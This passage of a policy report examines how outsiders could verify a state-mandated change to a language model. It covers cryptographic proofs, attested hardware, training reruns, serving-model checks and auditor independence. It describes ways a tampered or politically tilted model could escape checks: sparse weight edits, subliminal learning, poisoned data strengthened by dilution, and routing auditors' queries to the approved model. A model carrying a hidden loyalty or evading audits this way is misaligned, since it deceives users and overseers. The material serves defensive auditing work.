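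Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *zkLLMPoT* that proving a full training run of a large language model remains impractical, so they prove the trained model's score on test texts instead. The developer commits to the weights, the verifier then chooses the texts, and the developer proves the committed model's score on them. For texts of 512 tokens, this took 131 seconds on a model with 13 billion weights, counting only the main operations. A verifier could use this method for paired tests by asking for the scores of both the original and the changed model on questions the developer could not have prepared for. However, the proof uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so the scores may differ slightly from those of the model people use.

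Hiding the training data has both benefits and drawbacks when a state mandates the change. A developer could prove that it had trained the model faithfully on 5,000 committed examples even if 300 of them praised the governing party. Somebody has to read the examples before a proof that nobody has altered them is useful.

### Attested hardware

Some processors and GPUs can run software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. When the software starts, the hardware computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed statement is called an attestation. If a developer trains the model inside such an environment, the verifier can use the attestation to check which training code ran.

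Confidential computing adds much less computing overhead than a cryptographic proof. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the overhead on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs for the vendor Confidential.ai. Confidential computing slowed training by 10 to 13 percent for models with about 41 to 43 billion weights, and it slowed running well-configured models for users by 1 to 3 percent. They assumed, without testing, that the protection works.

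That assumption is doubtful here. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes how attackers with physical access to a machine have defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. A cloud customer can hope that nobody at the data centre wants to tamper with the hardware, but with a mandated change, the developer is one of the suspects and may own the machines. The verifier also has to trust the chip manufacturers, and the state behind the order may have power over them too.

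*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses protected hardware only for spot checks. The developer trains at nearly full speed on ordinary GPUs. It divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few training steps, and commits to the numbers that enter and leave every block. The verifier later picks blocks at random, and a protected processor recomputes them. The weights never leave the developer's premises, and the protected processor doesn't have to hold the whole model. The recomputed numbers only have to match within a tolerance for rounding, so very small alterations could pass.

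If someone tampered with 5 percent of the blocks, 59 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of hitting at least one. But if someone edited the weights once, in one block out of 1,000, the same 59 checks would find it only 6 percent of the time.

### What it would cost to check the poll update

Most of these systems are designed for training runs much larger than a typical mandated change would require. *Diffusion-Proof* (2026), a project on mathematical theorem proving, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on about 300,000 examples in roughly 96 GPU-hours. At that rate, training on 5,000 examples about polls would take about 1.6 GPU-hours. The table applies the overheads above to an update of this size.

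| Way of checking | GPU-hours for 5,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Rerun with standard software on the same hardware | 1.6 |
| Rerun that gives the same bits on any supported chip, 12 times slower | 20 |
| Original training in attested hardware, 13 percent slower | 1.8 |
| Zero-knowledge proof of LoRA training, 3 to 13 billion weights | 390 to 1,120 |

These figures are rough because the measurements come from different GPUs and models, and long examples take longer to process than short ones. Each extra pass through the examples would add the same amount again. The zero-knowledge proof takes hundreds of times as long as the training, but a developer could probably prove many steps at once, so 100 GPUs might finish the largest case in half a day.

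The computation needed for a rerun grows roughly in proportion to the size of the model. For a model 100 times larger, an ordinary rerun would take about 160 GPU-hours, and a rerun that is exact on any chip would take about 2,000. A government or a well-funded auditor could still afford that, so getting access to the original weights is likely to be harder than paying for the computation.

All this assumes that the developer makes the mandated change in a separate round of training. If the developer mixed the poll refusals into months of general training, the verifier would have to rerun all of that training as well.

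### Why a true record is not enough

If the rerun matches bit for bit, the verifier knows exactly which examples changed the model, but reading them may not reveal everything the model learned from them.

In the clearest case, some models acquired a love of cats from training only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, they told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, trained on these sequences, sometimes picked up the obsession. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated it in a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

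The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, so the cause is in dispute. The paper's experiments use models with public weights because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Even if the paper is right, this would do little to reassure a verifier, since LoRA is a convenient way to carry out an order and needs little computing power.

A developer would probably have a language model write the poll refusals. If someone had told that model to support the governing party, its preference might pass into refusals that look neutral. The training record should therefore include which model wrote the refusals and the full instructions it received. The verifier could also have the original model write new refusals under neutral instructions, train a second copy of it on those, and compare the two trained models.

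Automatic screening doesn't solve the problem either, because training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in October 2026 in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. In November, Clarke and colleagues found in small models that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data that does little on its own (*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*). A verifier who approves a ministry's examples and a contractor's examples separately therefore can't conclude that the combination is safe.

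The verifier still has to test the changed model, but a true record makes those tests more informative. If the model leans towards the governing party, the cause must lie in the listed examples, the settings or the seed. At 1.6 GPU-hours per run, the verifier could train dozens of variants, each without some of the examples, and see which omissions make the lean disappear.

### Checking which model answers users

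The last step in the chain is the identity claim, that the service people use runs the approved weights, system prompt and filters.

A service may use the wrong model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution. If P is the distribution of answers from the approved model, R that of the other model, and ε the share of requests that the other model answers, users get answers from the mixture

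> (1 − ε)P + εR

The smaller ε is, the more answers an auditor needs. The auditor also needs a trusted copy of the approved model to know what P looks like.

*API-TAIL* (2026) uses only the returned text. It calculates how surprising each answer would be if it came from the approved model. Harmless choices, such as how much randomness the service allows, shift all the answers together, so the test removes that shift and counts the answers that are still unusually surprising. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of 26 honest services. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

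Researchers developed these tests to catch resellers who save money by substituting a cheaper model. A model with a slight political tilt would resemble the approved one much more closely than a cheap substitute does, so it would be harder to detect. API-TAIL also treats a service's default system prompt as a legitimate setting, and *KBF* (2026), another test for substitution, tolerates changed system prompts by design. This is reasonable when testing resellers, who often add their own instructions. But if a ministry had the developer add an instruction to the system prompt to speak well of the government, the model might still pass such a test.

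A dishonest provider could also recognize the auditor's questions and send only those to the approved model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. The questions should therefore resemble ordinary traffic and come from many accounts.

Recomputing past answers is a stricter check. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports tests of two widely used programs for serving language models. Repeated runs gave identical bits as long as the type of GPU, the software, its settings and the number of requests processed together stayed the same. The only exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. The setup rarely changes, so a developer would need to log only one extra number for each pass through the model. An auditor could then choose past requests and recompute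 them exactly.

The auditor doesn't need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program that predicts every bit of the result on several types of NVIDIA GPU, and checked it on a model with 4 billion weights. Rounding errors complicate rerunning training, but here they help identify what is running, because a different model or an undeclared change to the software would usually produce different last digits.

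For the poll order, the developer would commit to everything the model received for each request, including the system prompt, and to the numbers the model computed. A user with a suspicious answer about pensions could hand over the saved conversation, and the verifier would recompute it with the approved weights and instructions. If the developer had secretly rewritten the question or steered the model's activations, as Anthropic's invisible safeguard could do in June 2026, the verifier's numbers would not match the developer's. The verifier also has to recompute the filters' decisions, because if a filter blocks a question before it reaches the model, the model computes no numbers to compare.

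Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a committed model produced an answer, without revealing the weights, but they are too slow to use for every conversation. Jin and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 15 minutes for a single token from a model with 13 billion weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of the model's layers. Even so, proving took about 95 seconds for the small model TinyLlama with eight tokens of text. A developer could use such proofs for spot checks.

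Attested hardware has low enough overhead to cover every conversation. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the auditor's tests run inside a trusted execution environment, and the signed results go into a public registry. A user's software can then check whether the service it connects to runs the model that passed. The prototype used Meta's Llama 3.1. An unannounced update would change the model's hash, so an app could warn its user or refuse to connect until the registry listed the new version.

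However, the attestation covers only the software the machine loaded at startup. A system prompt usually arrives later, as data, and a filter may run on another machine. To cover both, the developer would have to build the approved prompt and filters into the attested software and make it reject any others. Every block list update, even a routine weekly one, would then require a new hash and a new registry entry.

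## Who does the checking, and what they may see

A verifier can't rerun the training or recompute a saved answer without weights, examples and logs that only the developer holds, so someone, often the state, has to decide which outsiders get access. In the poll example, a national AI institute might test and certify the changed model. But the ministers who set the institute's budget belong to the party that a hidden tilt would help, so opposition voters would have little reason to trust the certificate, even if the institute's work was flawless. The federal testers who endorsed Fable 5's new safeguards had a similar problem, because they worked for the department that announced the agreement.

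### The executive as its own examiner

In July 2026, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman described this conflict in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. They accept that US executive agencies have good reasons to look for some hidden objectives. Civilian testers would want to know if a model favoured its developer, and military teams would want to find a foreign backdoor. But no agency has an incentive to look for objectives that favour the executive itself. According to the essay, every institution now positioned to evaluate the leading models belongs to the executive branch, and its evaluations are classified.

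The executive can also pressure developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. The Commerce Department controls export licences for chips, and other agencies can bring antitrust cases. A company that hopes for a contract or a faster approval might even tilt its model without being asked, which would leave a verifier with no order to check the change against.

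Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team, perhaps by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised it on science. The team would test the models that government offices use and report to Congress and, where possible, the public. In the meantime, independent researchers would test the commercial versions, which many officials also use. Companies might welcome the testing, because they could tell an official who wanted a secret loyalty built into a model that auditors would find it.

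That reply is only as convincing as the audits. The essay itself notes that the one team limited to querying the model failed to find the planted objective in Anthropic's 2025 game, and most outside researchers have no better access. Congress may also be reluctant to check when the president's party controls it. The essay shows that the executive has a motive and the means to plant a loyalty, but not that any administration has done so. Its nearest precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts. An appeals court found this coercive, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

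### When public bodies take part

There are still good reasons to involve government testers. They can hold security clearances, draw on classified knowledge of how hostile states attack, and use legal powers to demand access. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, to see when public bodies conduct audits themselves. It found more public involvement where risks were severe or uncertain, claims were expensive to verify, and the information was sensitive.

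In civil aviation, public bodies help to develop the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and a public body supervises them. Radio devices are too numerous and varied for an agency to check each one.

Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in AI tests that need access to a model's internals or concern critical risks. Private auditors could handle most black-box tests and reviews of company management, under public oversight. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff. Stein and colleagues compared how existing regimes divide the work but did not measure how effective the audits were.

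By this logic, a public body should inspect the weights, because a mandated change involves sensitive information and is costly to verify. This assumes that the public body is the more independent party. A ministry that ordered a change to a model may have a reason to hide what else the change does, while an aviation agency has no obvious reason to hide a faulty wing. Stein and colleagues also describe publicly appointed auditors, outside specialists whom the company does not choose. For the poll order, a court or a parliamentary committee led by the opposition, rather than a ministry, could appoint them.

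### Four levels of assurance

An auditor's access limits what the auditor can conclude. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. The table lists the checks on a mandated change that each level's access would allow. Each level includes the access of the levels above it in the table.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Checks this allows | What can still escape |
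|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months of black-box access to several versions, with next-token scores and filters that the auditor can switch off | Paired tests, Diff Mining, false positive rates of filters | Any intentional concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months of partial access to internals, samples of training logs and data, staff interviews | Reading training examples, some tests of internals, statistical tests of which model is running | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
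| 3. High | Years of full white-box access, with the training data and cryptographic records of training | Full comparison of weights and activations, audits for hidden objectives, reruns of training | Collusion, compromised monitoring or hardware |
| 4. Very high | Continuous access, tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Attested training, proof of which model, prompt and filters answer users | Entirely new ways to cheat, unknown flaws in cryptography |

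At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 4, the auditor could confirm that a company had obeyed agreed limits on fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat.

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. Some of the authors work for organizations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit if auditing grows.

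The first two levels can reveal mistakes and negligence but are much less likely to detect deliberate deception. A level 1 audit of the poll update could confirm that the model withholds polls and might find a side effect in its answers about pensions. It might also find clumsy covert behaviour, but it could not rule out a well-hidden backdoor.

The levels describe audits of whole companies, but a mandated change is much smaller in scope. If the developer made the change separately, a verifier could get level 3 evidence for that one update without spending years inside the company.

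This narrower audit would reveal little about the developer's other models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can approve a company's most visible system without examining a riskier version, such as one fine-tuned for a particular customer. In the poll example, the auditor could clear the public chat model and never see a version the developer supplies to schools.

Brundage and colleagues also define the levels with the company as the likely deceiver. They say auditors should be free of political influence, but they expect level 4 to need government involvement for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. If the government is also a suspect, some level 4 auditors have to come from outside its control.

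### Possible verifiers

**Courts** can compel a company to produce documents, and can read orders that gag rules hide from everyone else. But they rarely have staff who can test a model, and they usually act only after somebody sues. A court could appoint technical experts and let a security-cleared public advocate tell them what to test. Directing tests would go well beyond the advocate's role in the Apple case.

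**Legislative auditors** do not report to the ministers who issue orders. They can build expertise between cases and examine changes that nobody has complained about. However, the legislative majority that controls their budget may also support the government.

**Foreign institutes**, such as the UK AI Security Institute, can have expert staff and government clearances without depending on the state that issued the order. They still need that state's permission to see sensitive material. The June order on Fable 5 barred foreign nationals from using the model, so as written it would also have shut out foreign testers.

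**Private auditors** can specialize and expand quickly, but many depend on developers for access. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that METR receives computing credits from the companies whose models it tests. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), METR used $400,000 in tokens to investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and OpenAI, which was involved in the incident, paid for the credits.

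**The public** can check models with open weights without needing permission, and can repeat one another's tests, as with CrowdStrike's claims about DeepSeek-R1. But they may lack the original model, as they did in that case. Developers could provide it by publishing the weights from immediately before and after a mandated change, though developers of closed models are unlikely to agree.

### Verification organizations in US law

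Several American laws and bills would create independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies that assess AI systems under official rules. California's SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026, and a state agency has until January 1, 2028, to publish criteria for choosing these organizations (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers do not have to hire one. A verifier must be independent of the company it assesses, but that company may pay it if the payment does not depend on the result.

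A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry and bans unregistered people and companies from conducting AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A registry can keep out unqualified auditors, but it also gives the state some control over who may check its orders.

Illinois went further in July by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law. Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Virginia has ordered only a study of verification organizations, according to Fathom (2026), which campaigns for such organizations. Connecticut's legislature has approved a voluntary pilot programme.

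The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with sponsors from both parties. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could demand unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff, and would report at least every six months.

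The bill's licensing provisions would require verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry but not from the government, which is a serious gap when the government mandates the change. An official in the Commerce Department would grant and revoke the licences. The Secretary of Commerce could also restrict a model in an emergency and describe the corrective action that would remove the danger. One department could therefore order a change, license the verifiers who assess the developer, and settle disputes about what the developer may redact from their reports.

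The bill also covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. A licensed verifier would therefore have no duty to look for a slant towards the governing party. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report each year on the verifiers' independence, but again only on their independence from the industry.

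LegiScan listed the *FRONTIER Act* as pending in committee in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new auditing duties on developers. That could affect the Illinois requirement.

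### Leaks and evasion

Developers can object that any verifier with access to the weights might leak them or have them stolen, and a thief could run the model without its filters. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share valuable secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict controls. AI auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises, use monitored devices, and divide the work so that no auditor sees everything. Researchers working with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a system that protects both the model and the auditor's questions inside attested hardware, though only on small models that were not in public use.

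A verifier can reduce the risk further by asking only for what each check needs, such as next-token scores for Diff Mining. If the update is a LoRA adapter, a thief would have little use for it without the original model.

If the verifier works on the developer's premises, the developer might watch the tests and learn how to pass them. Brundage and colleagues say a secure environment should prevent this too. For the poll update, the verifier could bring a computer into the developer's building, run the tests on it, and leave its storage behind to be destroyed.

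Disclosing which harmful requests get through a filter can also help attackers evade it, and the public mainly needs to know which harmless requests it blocks. The verifier could immediately publish the false positive rate and some examples of wrongly blocked requests, but wait to describe the harmful requests that get through until the developer has had time to fix the filter. Even the harmless examples reveal something about the boundary between what the filter blocks and what it allows, so a verifier of a filter against bioweapons should publish fewer of them than a verifier of the poll filter.

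Redactions need limits as well. The FRONTIER Act would let developers remove details about "risk-prevention mechanisms" from public reports, and those details might include the evidence that a filter blocks too much. Developers would have to describe and justify each redaction. As a further safeguard, a verifier could publish a cryptographic commitment to the full report on the day it is finished.

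### Who chooses and pays

A developer that chooses its own auditor can avoid strict auditors. Brundage and colleagues point out that a fixed fee does not solve this, because an auditor may still hope for more work or continued access. They recommend disclosing financial ties, limiting how much income an auditor gets from any one client, and requiring waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators.

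For mandated changes, a central fund would also have to be independent of the state, or auditors would have a reason to please the state instead of the developer. Developers could pay a fixed levy into the fund, and a court could choose auditors at random from a list of qualified ones. Whoever keeps the list should test the auditors with planted cases and publish their error rates, because an auditor can be independent and still miss problems.

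The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. A certificate that covers only catastrophic risks could have this effect if a developer presented it as proof that the model was politically neutral.

### Auditors with opposed interests

Foreign verifiers have motives of their own. A rival government might exaggerate a small bias to embarrass the state that issued the order, or find a real backdoor and keep it secret for its own use. An ally might stay silent to avoid a quarrel. Domestic verifiers can have similar problems. For example, an auditor chosen by the opposition has a reason to find a bias towards the government.

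Several auditors who want different results could check the change. For the poll order, the government, the main opposition party and a press-freedom group could each choose a team. Each team would receive the same models and training examples, work separately and publish its own report.

Suppose each team has a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden tilt and a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one team finds the tilt is

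> 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

But the chance of at least one false alarm also rises, to about 6 percent (1 − 0.98³). If two of the three teams had to find the tilt independently, the false alarm rate would fall to about 0.1 percent, but the detection rate would drop back to 50 percent.

A better rule is to let any team raise an alarm and have another team test that specific finding. Confirming that a model praises the governing party when asked about pensions is much easier than discovering it among thousands of subjects. The first team should therefore hand over its questions, the model's saved answers and the scoring rules. A false accusation would then be hard to sustain, whatever the motive.

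The gain from real teams would be smaller than calculated, because teams that use the same published tools will often miss the same things. At least one team should therefore start from the training examples and another from the finished model. The calculation also assumes that every team reports what it finds. A team that hoped to exploit a backdoor would stay silent, and the others would learn of it only if they found it themselves.

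The teams should agree on a publication date before they start. A short delay gives the developer time to correct factual errors and fix dangerous holes, but the government could use a delay to hide a bad result from voters. For the poll order, the teams could publish their verdicts well before the election and hold back only the details that would help people evade the filter.
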